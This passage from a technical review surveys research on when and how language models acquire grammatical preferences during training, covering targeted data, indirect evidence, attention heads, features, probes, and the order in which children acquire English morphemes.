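| Noun left behind, joined clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 52.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| Reflexive binding and c-command | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

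Accuracy rose on eight of the nine paradigms but stayed below 50% on two of those eight. The most striking gain was on binding with a moved phrase, where the model has to prefer "It's herself who Karen criticized" to "It's herself who criticized Karen". The smallest dose, about 30 examples processed 20 times each, raised accuracy on this paradigm from 37.2% to 72.3%.

Some of the smaller gains could be noise, since the study gives one score per condition. On binding with a moved phrase, the eight models trained on examples of other structures scored between 28.1% and 50.8%, well below the 72.3% of the model trained on examples of that structure. On islands in subject clauses, the other models scored up to 49.5%, close to the targeted model's 52.2%, so that gain could be noise. On the "only" paradigm, two of the other models reached about 45% without any targeted examples of it, so roughly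 half of the 48-point gain there may come from something the targeted documents have in common.

The paradigm that didn't improve depends on c-command, a relation between phrases in the tree diagram of a sentence. A phrase c-commands whatever is inside the phrase it combines with. In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the whole subject c-commands the reflexive because it combines with "healed themselves", but "Alice" doesn't because it combines only with "about". A reflexive must refer to something that c-commands it, so "herself" would be ungrammatical here even though "Alice" is the nearest noun.

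Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that this paradigm is hard because of the long distance and the misleading noun nearby, and that the model may need many more examples to learn it. Their scores on a related task, subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, are consistent with this. That task also requires ignoring a nearby noun, and the model was right on only 62.6% of pairs without added text and 59.5% with the c-command examples.

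Rarity seems to be the obstacle for some structures, while for others more examples are not enough, at least in these amounts. The effect on timing is less clear, because Renduchintala and Bhatia measured accuracy only at the end of training in these experiments. Extra examples could raise final accuracy by making learning start earlier, making it faster or preventing a later decline.

For the moved phrase, the 30 examples may have preserved an early tendency towards the right answer rather than produced it sooner. This is plausible because GPT-2's accuracy on the moved phrase rose and then fell in the run on 10 billion tokens. If so, the examples would hardly change when accuracy first crosses a threshold, but they would affect whether it stays above it.

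Researchers could settle this by saving checkpoints. At the study's batch size, the smallest dose is about one example every 25 steps, so they could test the model before and after individual examples.

### Learning a structure from related sentences

Thirty examples could hardly teach a model what a reflexive is, so it must have learned most of that from other sentences in the training text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) uses a distinction from research on children between direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence for a structure is a sentence that contains it. Indirect evidence is a sentence from which the learner has to infer that the structure is grammatical. For example, "The actresses healed themselves" is indirect evidence about reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause.

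Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested how far indirect evidence can take a model. In their method, filtered-corpus training, researchers delete the sentences that contain a structure, train a new model on the rest and test it on the missing structure. They did this with English Wikipedia for 15 grammatical contrasts from BLiMP. The models could still learn, and accuracy generally fell only modestly, according to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

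This changes the simple account of timing. If examples of related structures count too, but with a lower weight, the rate r becomes

r = r(direct) + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the frequencies of the related structures and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. Suppose a structure occurs once per million tokens and a related one occurs 1,000 times, with a weight of 0.01. The total is 1 + 10 = 11, so deleting every direct example would delay learning by only about 10%. Two structures that are equally rare could then have very different dates. Weights can also be negative, when related sentences favour the wrong answer.

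Dai and colleagues looked for the sentences that carry this indirect evidence, using influence functions. These estimate how a model would change if one sentence were missing from its training text, without training the model again:

change in L ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

L is the model's loss on a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ lists how the training loss on sentence i responds to a small change in each parameter, and q does the same for L. H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The estimate is large and positive if training on sentence i moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers L, in which case removing the sentence would raise L.

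L cannot be based on accuracy, which jumps when a margin crosses zero and is flat everywhere else. Dai and colleagues used a smooth alternative for each pair:

loss = -log [1 / (1 + e^(-margin))]

A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, and one with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, so the method mostly finds sentences that support weak preferences.

They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of the 15 contrasts, they ranked all the sentences by a version of this estimate that keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating. They then left out the direct examples and took the next 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence. To check the estimates, they removed these sentences and retrained each model from the same starting parameters.

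For every contrast in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The average extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was fairly specific: removing the evidence for one contrast lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. Shared vocabulary explains little of the effect, because removing the 60,000 sentences closest in wording to the test pairs lowered accuracy less, and the influential sentences resembled the test pairs much more in structure than in wording.

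One of the influential sentences for c-command is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". As in the test pairs, the reflexive must agree with the head of the subject, not with a noun inside it, although here that noun is in a prepositional phrase. Contrasts within the same BLiMP phenomenon also shared more evidence, with an average overlap of 11.7%, compared with 5.8% between phenomena.

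However, the filter determines what counts as indirect evidence. For agreement between determiners and nouns, it catches only nouns on BLiMP's list, so a sentence with "those products" counts as indirect evidence even though it contains the structure being tested. In such cases, the study shows that models generalise from some words to others, which is a weaker result than learning one structure from another.

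The largest losses were mostly on contrasts that the models had barely learned, such as "ever" in questions, where initial accuracy was 31%. The "only" contrast was an exception, since the models were initially right on 82% of its pairs but lost 42 points more than with random removal. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's study, the preference about "only" also shifted substantially when the added text targeted something else. An acquisition date for such a fragile preference probably reflects the particular corpus more than the structure.

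Related sentences can also make an error more probable. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, studied mistakes like "Mom laughed the baby", which children sometimes make. According to one theory, children stop because they keep hearing "made the baby laugh" where the shorter form would have expressed the same meaning. They trained GPT-2 models on 26 million words from CHILDES after removing either all the "made … laugh" sentences or an equal number of other sentences with "laugh", and did the same for five other verbs. If the theory held for these models, removing the "made … laugh" sentences should have made the error more probable, but for most of the verbs, removing such sentences made it less probable.

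They suggest that the models learn to link two patterns, "boil the water" and "make the water boil", from verbs like "boil" that allow both. To test this, they scored sentences immediately before and after each training batch that contained a "made … laugh" sentence. The probabilities of the correct pattern and the error tended to rise and fall together. This comes closer to observing the moment of learning than anything else in this literature. But the two test sentences use nearly the same words, so a batch that only made "laugh" more probable would have raised both probabilities.

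### The amount and kind of text

More text of the same kind improves accuracy at a predictable but diminishing rate. In the Romanian experiments by Popa and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in text (8.6 for GPT-2 and 9.1 for GPT-BERT), so it grew roughly with the logarithm of the corpus size. Doubling the text therefore adds about 2.7 points, whether the corpus grows from 1 to 2 million words or from 4 to 8 million. These figures all come from finished models, so they don't show when learning happens within a single training run.

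The same relation can express the quality of a corpus as an amount of text. At 1 million words, a mixture of speech to children, children's books and subtitles gave GPT-2 an accuracy 5.4 points higher than captions from children's videos did. That is worth

10^(5.4 / 8.6) ≈ 4.2

times as many words of captions. For GPT-BERT, the advantage was 3.9 points, or a factor of about 2.7. The speech to children was not responsible. In samples of 238,600 words each, books and subtitles did about 4 points better than captions, and CHILDES did much worse. The age of the intended audience made little difference. Captions for ages 0 to 4 and for ages 5 to 8 gave results 2.1 points apart for GPT-2 and 0.2 points apart for GPT-BERT.

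The Romanian result conflicts with the idea that speech to children is especially good for learning grammar. BabyBERTa's success on Zorro had encouraged that idea. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues tested it in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) by training models on CHILDES and on equal amounts of Wikipedia in English, French and German. The corpora had between 2.3 and 4.3 million words. The table shows the results for GPT-2-style models.

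| Test | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement, English | 60% | 71% |
| Subject-verb agreement, French | 64% | 80% |
| Subject-verb agreement, German | 69% | 81% |

The CHILDES model's advantage on Zorro comes partly from paradigms with questions, which make up 40% of the English CHILDES text by Padovani and colleagues' count. Word frequency could similarly affect the agreement results, since a model does better on words that are common in its training text. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS, using only words that occur in both corpora. They made two versions, choosing words from ten frequency bands in CHILDES for one and in Wikipedia for the other. They also used the same verb in both sentences of each pair and scored only the verb. In English, the Wikipedia model still scored higher,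 by 72% to 63% on the CHILDES version and by 75% to 63% on the Wikipedia version. It also scored higher in French and German.

One reason may be the frequency of relative clauses, which often place an attractor between a subject and its verb. Güven, Rogers and van der Goot (2025), in *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, found them in 0.8% of CHILDES sentences and 11.5% of sentences in Simple English Wikipedia. A corpus can therefore help a model learn one structure and delay another, which should affect the order of learning as well as the speed, although Choshen and colleagues found that differences due to the corpus shrink as training goes on. However, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß found that the mix of sentence types had no substantial effect on the learning curves of German models.

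A later study did follow models through training. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, adult conversation, Wikipedia and a mix of British books, periodicals and other writing. They tested subject-verb agreement with FIT-CLAMS. To test verb meaning, they replaced the verb in sentences like "You can sit out here by me" with an equally common one, such as "try".

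With every corpus, accuracy on verb meaning rose during the first epoch while agreement stayed near chance, but how long agreement lagged depended on the training text. The lag was longest with speech to children. After one epoch, the model trained on it was right on almost 80% of the pairs about meaning and fewer than 60% of those about agreement, and the gap remained wide to the end of training. With the written corpora, agreement caught up quickly after the third epoch. Adult conversation was in between, so part of the effect comes from spoken language in general.

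This order can hold even though OLMo 2 and Pythia learn grammatical form before the meaning of constructions, because the tests involve very different kinds of meaning. A model can notice that "try" is odd near "on the other stool" just by knowing which words occur together. Padovani and colleagues also trained models on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, which removes most of English syntax. For models trained on speech to children, accuracy on verb meaning fell from 92.9% to about 80%. Models can evidently pass most of the test without syntax, whereas understanding "let alone" requires relating two parts of a sentence to each other.

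### Simple sentences first

Parents adapt their speech to a child's level, so ordering a training text from simple to complex might help models too. Güven and colleagues first checked whether CHILDES has such an order. They wrote about 300 search patterns for parsed sentences, and these covered 71% of the English part. They sorted the sentences into simple sentences, questions and complex sentences to match three stages that researchers have proposed for children.

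The text showed no clear stages by age. Complex sentences rose from 14.6% at ages 1 to 2 to 23.8% at ages 5 to 6, but they made up 21% of what adults said to babies under 1. Simple sentences became less common after age 2 and then more common again between 5 and 6. The average may hide more orderly changes for individual children, because each age group combines different activities, such as free play and reading aloud, and children who develop at different speeds.

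They then trained GPT-2 models on 77 million tokens of sorted sentences from CHILDES and other sources, in five orders with four seeds per order.

| Order of the text | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% |
| Simple, then questions, then complex | 69.9% |
| Simple, then complex | 70.5% |
| Gradual shift from simple to complex | 71.0% |
| Three stages, then a mixed review | 70.0% |
| Mixed text, three stages, mixed text | 70.4% |

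No order beat random order, and the differences are about as large as those between seeds. The choice of sentences mattered more than their order. A model trained on the full 131 million tokens in random order scored 70.2%, so the sorted sentences did at least as well with about 40% less text. These scores are again from the end of training, so they could miss a difference in timing. A model that gets its complex sentences last may well learn relative clauses later and still finish at the same level.

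A second experiment suggests why starting with simple sentences doesn't help. Güven and colleagues trained models on 2 million tokens of a single sentence type and measured how well they predicted the others. On relative clauses, a model trained on relative clauses had a perplexity of 608, one trained on sentences joined by words like "and" or "because" had 776, and one trained on bare subject-verb sentences had 31,537. Some of this gap must be due to vocabulary, since many of the subject-verb items are as short as "Run!" and use few different words. But models trained on complex sentences generally predicted other complex types better than models trained on simple sentences did, so there is little reason to expect simple sentences to prepare a model for complex ones.

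## What changes inside the model when the preference appears

Training text can change a model's preferences only by changing its parameters, so researchers have also looked inside models for what produces a preference. They mostly track attention heads and features. For each word, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the words the model can draw on, and words with more weight contribute more to the head's output. A feature is a pattern in the model's hidden states. One might be active on plural nouns, for example, and another on words ending in "-ists".

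A head or feature that produces a preference has to develop before the preference or along with it. But the fact that a head or feature develops first is only weak evidence that it produces the preference, because many things improve at once early in training.

### Attention between linked words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three seeds on Wikipedia and books and followed it for 300,000 steps. They wanted to know when its attention heads begin to connect words that have a grammatical link, called a dependency. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", the noun it describes, and "nests" depends on "builds", the verb whose object it is.

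Chen and colleagues took each head's guess about word i to be the word that shares the most attention with it in either direction:

guess(i) = the word j with the largest value of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word i to word j. For each type of dependency, such as adjective and noun, they picked the head with the most correct guesses. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of dependencies that these heads get right. As in Muckatira and colleagues' measurements, a head can score well just by attending to a neighbouring word, which would be enough to link "ugly" to "nests".

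To date each change, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f:

break = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t - Δ)]

In all three runs, UAS rose sharply within a short window and then levelled off. Soon after UAS began to rise, BLiMP accuracy began to rise faster too. Both changes happened during a steep fall in prediction error between steps 20,000 and 30,000, or about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. Most parts of BLiMP improved when overall accuracy sped up, though a few had got worse when UAS began its rise.

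The bends remained when Chen and colleagues replaced both accuracy scores with continuous measures, so they are not an effect of thresholds. A change in the learning rate did not cause them either, since its initial rise had ended by step 10,000. But the evidence for the order of the two bends comes from three runs. Chen and colleagues also examined five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models. In those runs, UAS and BLiMP accuracy both rose within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first.

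### Suppressing and encouraging the links

At the first bend, BERT also suddenly became better at predicting hidden words from contexts of every length tested. Any of these improvements, or a common cause behind them, could have led to the later rise in BLiMP accuracy. Switching off attention heads in the finished model could show that the model had come to depend on them, but not that it had needed them to learn.

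Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L(prediction) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) is the strongest attention that any head places between the linked words i and j, and the sum covers all the dependencies that a parsing program found. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks for which the models received some further training.

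| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the links were suppressed throughout training, neither the UAS curve nor the BLiMP accuracy curve had a clear bend, and BLiMP accuracy ended 7 points lower than the normal model's. A general loss of quality probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because the model with encouraged links predicted text much worse than the suppressed model but matched the normal model on BLiMP.

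The timing also changed as expected if the links matter. Brief suppression made the jump in UAS come earlier and longer suppression delayed it, but the rise in BLiMP accuracy still followed the jump. This is much better evidence than the original coincidence, because Chen and colleagues changed the links and the preference changed too.

They conclude that the links are necessary for grammatical abilities, which is too strong. The suppressed model scored 67%, 7 points below the normal model, and kept about 70% of the normal model's gain over chance. The 7-point difference is just under twice its standard error of about 3.6 points.

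The penalty may also have suppressed attention to nearby words in general, because syntactically linked words tend to be close together. In the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not linked would show whether the model had needed syntactic links or just nearby words.

Stronger links did not improve BLiMP accuracy beyond the normal level. Among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy, although the R² they report, -317, cannot be a squared correlation. A model may need some attention of this kind but not benefit from more. This would also explain why BLiMP accuracy in the encouraged model began rising sharply before UAS had levelled off.

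The suppressed model also learned in a different way. Its prediction error began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual, apparently because it was using more distant context. Models released from the penalty around that step performed worst, and models released much later never showed the jump in UAS. Suppressing the links for only 3,000 steps gave a small benefit, but it faded with longer training.

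### Specialized heads and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted UAS to causal models in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They trained GPT-2 models with at most two layers on 10 billion tokens and also tested Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Besides syntactic attention, they measured induction heads, which copy earlier text. If a text contains "Carlo Rossi" and later "Carlo", an induction head attends to "Rossi" and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

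In the small GPT-2 models, the preference began to appear before the syntactic heads did. BLiMP accuracy was already rising at 4 million tokens, paused between about 32 and 64 million, when the heads emerged, and then rose again. The first rise may reflect word frequencies and short sequences. In Pythia, BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after syntactic attention passed the chosen threshold at about 512 million tokens. At that stage, each Pythia checkpoint comes at twice the token count of the one before, so the two changes may be several hundred million tokens apart.

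Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well a model predicts human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly if it has a high surprisal. To measure the fit, they compared two regressions, one with the model's surprisals and one without, both of which included word length and frequency:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal - log-likelihood without surprisal

Oh and Schuler found that this fit to reading times improves until about 2 billion tokens of training and then declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size of their GPT-2 models, which changed when the specialized heads emerged. The point of best fit moved with the heads instead of staying at 2 billion tokens. This held for three of the four collections of reading times, and the fourth has known errors in its data. A model with no attention layers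 showed no decline.

They then tested two possible causes. They switched off one head at a time in trained models and found that removing specialized heads did not consistently improve the fit. The correlations had opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

They also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on either syntactic attention or copying. The syntactic penalty brought UAS close to zero and lowered BLiMP accuracy, with stronger penalties lowering it more, which supports Chen and colleagues' result in a causal model. It also generally improved the fit to reading times at the end of training. The copying penalty had mixed effects, and many of the penalised models still showed some decline. Syntactic attention therefore seems to help a model prefer grammatical sentences, but also to make its predictions less like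 human readers' as training continues.

### Features that appear, persist and vanish

The same attention score can be computed at any checkpoint, but features are harder to follow. If researchers extract features from each checkpoint separately, they get separate lists and cannot tell which entries correspond. Bayazit and colleagues used a crosscoder, a small network that learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once:

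f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

x_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c for a given word of text, and f lists how active each feature is on that word. The matrix E_c translates the hidden state into features, D_c translates the features back, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂_c towards x_c while keeping few features active. Because all the checkpoints share f, a given feature can be compared across them.

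Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. To find the features that matter for subject-verb agreement, they estimated how much the margin would shrink if a feature were set to zero. They call this the indirect effect, IE, and calculated each checkpoint's share of it:

share of checkpoint c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|

The table gives the shares of some Pythia features at three stages of training.

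| The feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word pieces were present at 128 million training tokens, when agreement accuracy was still near chance. By 4 billion tokens, when accuracy was above 90%, features for groups of words had become important, including one for plural quantifiers such as "many". Many of the features that mattered most at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion, but others vanished and new ones appeared, even though accuracy hardly changed. In OLMo-1B, features for more general categories kept appearing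 until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

The multilingual BLOOM-1B also kept reorganising after its accuracy levelled off. For each language, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features that mattered most for number agreement. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of these features after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

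A stable preference can therefore rest on changing internal features. The evidence is weaker on whether features develop before or after the model's performance improves, because Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or hidden states had already changed. They had no checkpoints between 1 and 4 billion tokens, so the crosscoder cannot show whether the feature for plural nouns developed before or after the model improved on harder agreement sentences.

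The reported move from specific words to general categories also depends on how people label features. Bayazit and colleagues labeled each feature after reading the passages that activated it most, and they acknowledge that this is subjective. Prepositions, for example, are a category but also a short list of very common words, so a feature that responds to them may not be especially abstract.

### Questions and topicalized sentences

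We can test a mechanism more directly by changing a hidden state and checking whether the model's prediction changes as expected. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, did this for filler-gap dependencies in a small GPT-2 model trained on BabyLM's 100 million words. They compared questions with topicalized sentences, in which the object moves to the front, as in "The author, the teacher liked". Both have a gap after the verb, but questions are common, while topicalization is rare in text and almost absent from speech to children.

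After "Who did the teacher like", the model should predict a question mark. After "Did the teacher like", it should predict an object such as "him". Desai and Nair looked for a single direction, a, in the hidden states that carries this difference. They then copied the value along that direction from the sentence with a moved phrase (the source) into the one without (the base):

h(new) = h(base) + a aᵀ [h(source) - h(base)]

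If the direction carries the dependency, the model should now expect a question mark after "Did the teacher like". The score adds up the change in the log-odds:

score = log [P(him) / P(?)] before the change + log [P(?) / P(him)] after it

A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 3 means the odds changed by a factor of about 20 (using natural logarithms). To test whether the two constructions share a mechanism, Desai and Nair learned the direction from one and applied it to the other.

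| Direction learned from | Applied to | Score at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.8 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.2 |

A direction learned from topicalization had 74% as much effect on questions as one learned from questions. A direction learned from questions had 63% as much effect on topicalization as one learned from topicalization. The model evidently shares much of the mechanism between the two constructions, but not all of it. The effect was also stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things, so the mechanism depends partly on the words.

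The scores grew gradually, from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to about 3 at 10 million, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Questions transferred less well, although Desai and Nair had expected them to transfer better because they are much more common. The difference disappeared when training continued beyond 100 million tokens.

These scores are hard to compare with the point in training when a preference appears. A perfect swap would make the model's predictions for the base sentence match those for the source, so the score can hardly exceed the normal difference between the two. If an early model assigns "him" about the same probability after both sentences, the score is low however the model is organised internally. Measuring preference accuracy at the same checkpoints would help show whether a low score reflects a missing mechanism or a missing preference. Desai and Nair also point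 out that punctuation marks may have influenced the result.

They did not test relative clauses. They report that Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald earlier found a partly shared mechanism across seven filler-gap constructions in the fully trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which learned from thousands of times as much text.

### Dates from probes and parsing tests

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. If it can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the hidden states contain information that distinguishes them. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The paper is mainly about moral language, but one probe was trained to detect errors such as "She handed finished the report". The table lists the model's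 training step at which each of four probes reached 70% accuracy, averaged across the model's 16 layers.

| The probe distinguishes | Accuracy from single words alone | Step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

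The grammar probe's date corresponds to about 13 billion tokens. As Reblitz-Richardson notes, the dates follow how well a classifier can do from the words alone, without the model. The late date for grammar may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the model's progress. The method may also put grammar at a disadvantage because averaging the hidden states of all the words in a sentence can blur information about their order. The date comes from a single seed, and a cutoff other than 70% could change it a lot because the curve levels off only 7 points higher.

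In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara tested parsing, the ability to produce a grammatical analysis of a sentence. They briefly trained 24 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to write out a sentence's dependencies as a table. For each checkpoint and each of 33 languages, they trained a new, small set of added parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps of the original training, or about 4 to 8 billion tokens, the model could reproduce more than 90% of the words in the right format. Parsing scores are usable from that point on, but reproducing words in the right format is not yet evidence that the model has learned syntax.

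Indirect objects ("her" in "gave her a book") and clauses used as subjects ("What she said surprised him") came late in many languages, and their scores were unstable. Both are also rare in the data used for the test. The English training set has 293 clausal subjects in about 205,000 words, and the test set has only 25, so missing one lowers recall by 4 percentage points.

The extra training teaches the model a lot. OLMo 2 learned almost entirely from English text, yet after the extra training the finished model gave 92.1% of Czech words the right link and label, nearly matching its 92.4% in English. A good parsing score therefore shows that a checkpoint can quickly learn to parse a language, perhaps by applying what it knows about English, but not that it could already do so.

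The token counts don't show whether grammar probes succeed before or after preferences appear. The grammar probe's figure of 13 billion tokens is later than OLMo-1B's first gains in agreement, at 2 to 4 billion, and earlier than the 50 billion by which larger OLMo 2 models had reached about 80% on BLiMP. But these figures come from different models, tests and criteria, and the larger models may have reached 80% before 50 billion.

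### Why probes and preferences can disagree

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compares probes and probabilities on the same sentences. It covers 25 fully trained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, so it can't show when the preference appears during training, but it does show how far the two measures can differ. Its probe uses a direction, θ, that runs from the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones, the same kind of direction that Muckatira and colleagues used.

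The probe subtracts the average hidden state from a sentence's hidden state to get x, then classifies the sentence as grammatical if θᵀx is above 0. The study computed θ from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then applied the probe to BLiMP. It worked on 13% of the paradigms in the smallest Pythia model and 94% in the largest Qwen3 model. When used to choose between the two sentences of a pair, the probe ranged from 13.4 points less accurate than comparing the sentences' probabilities to 6.9 points more accurate. The probe tended to do better in larger models.

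The direction θ captures more than probability. When θ was computed from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The probe also detected errors starting at the word that made a sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before. Directions computed from one BLiMP phenomenon often worked on others, especially in larger models.

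A probe can detect a grammatical contrast in the model's hidden states before the model prefers grammatical sentences, because word frequency can still outweigh that contrast in the model's output. The probe is also trained on labelled examples, which the model never gets, so it can rely on a cue that the model does not use.

A probe can also succeed later, even if the model already uses the information. Many probes judge single sentences, which vary in much more than grammar, whereas a minimal pair cancels most of the other differences. Suppose grammatical sentences have an average score of +0.5 along some direction and ungrammatical ones -0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe that uses 0 as its cutoff is right about 69% of the time. If the scores of the two sentences in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has an average of 1 and a standard deviation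 of

√(2 × (1 - 0.9)) ≈ 0.45

Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the grammatical sentence then scores higher in about 99% of pairs. Under a 70% criterion, the preference would already count as having appeared, but the probe would not yet pass, although both use the same signal.

The model may also represent a contrast in a form that a simple probe misses, as apparently happened with one agreement paradigm in Muckatira and colleagues' small models. A more flexible probe might find the contrast sooner, but it could also learn more of the task by itself. Changing the hidden states, as Desai and Nair did, partly avoids this problem because it tests whether the information affects the model's predictions.

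## The order in which children acquire syntax

Most evidence about the order in which children acquire syntax comes from recordings of what they say, because a two-year-old can't complete the 67,000 sentence pairs that researchers can give every checkpoint of a model. Children typically speak in single words from about 9 to 18 months and combine two words from 18 to 24 months, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *First Language Acquisition*. For the next six months or so, their sentences grow longer but still leave out most word endings and small words such as "the".

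### Brown's fourteen morphemes

The best-known order for English comes from *A First Language* (Brown, 1973). Brown studied the conversations of three children he called Adam, Eve and Sarah, and tracked 14 grammatical morphemes. A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word or sentence, so "tools" has two, "tool" and the plural "-s".

A raw count of a morpheme shows little about whether a child has learned it, because the child may rarely need it. Brown therefore found the places where English requires the morpheme and calculated

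rate of use = times the child supplies the morpheme / times English requires it

A morpheme counted as acquired once the child supplied it in 90% of the places that required it, in three successive two-hour samples. "Two cookie", for example, requires a plural "-s" and lacks one. This criterion gives late dates, because a child may use a morpheme correctly some of the time for months before reaching 90%.

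Children develop at very different speeds, so Brown ordered his recordings by mean length of utterance (MLU) instead of age:

MLU = number of morphemes / number of utterances

A child who says "Juice in cup" (3 morphemes), "Daddy have tools" (4) and "Susie drinks" (3) has an MLU of about 3.3. The table shows Brown's order as given in *Functional category induction with theory-neutral cognitive biases* (Marcheva, Biberauer and Sun, 2025), with examples from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA). "Short form" means that English allows "'s" or "'m" in that position.

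| MLU | Morphemes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | "-ing", "in", "on", plural "-s" | Juice in cup. Daddy have tools. |
| 2.5 to 3 | Irregular past, possessive "'s", main verb "be" without a short form | Doggie ate bone. This is mine. |
| 3 to 3.75 | "A" and "the", regular past "-ed", third-person "-s" | He jumped high. Susie drinks. |
| 3.75 to 4.5 | Irregular third person, auxiliary "be" without a short form, main verb and auxiliary "be" with one | Kitty has a toy. Mommy's crying. |

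The order within a row can differ between children. According to ASHA, children have typically acquired all 14 by about age 4. The plural, the possessive and the third-person "-s" sound the same but fall into three different rows, so pronunciation alone cannot explain the order.

MLU is not an independent measure of development, though. When a child starts saying "tools" instead of "tool", the newly learned morpheme itself raises the MLU. The measure also depends on how the transcriber divides speech into utterances.

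*A cross-sectional study of the acquisition of grammatical morphemes in child speech* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 1973) used speech from a larger group than Brown's, 21 children aged 16 to 40 months, and found an order that correlated very highly with his. *Grammatical morpheme acquisition* (James and Khan, 1982) followed three more children for nine months and found only a low correlation. Both results can be right, because differences between individual children largely cancel out in a group of 21. Brown's order is therefore a good description of English-speaking children on average but a poorer guide to any one child.

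Brown concluded that complexity in meaning and grammar determined the order, not how often parents used the morphemes. De Villiers and de Villiers found the same in their group. "A" and "the" are among the most common words in English, yet they come only in the third row. The plural "-s" marks only number, while the "-s" in "drinks" depends on both number and tense, and children acquire it later. But complexity is hard to measure, and Brown doubted that counting grammatical features and rules was a meaningful way to do it. With only 14 morphemes, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these studies could have missed a moderate effect of frequency.

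### From simple clauses to embedded ones

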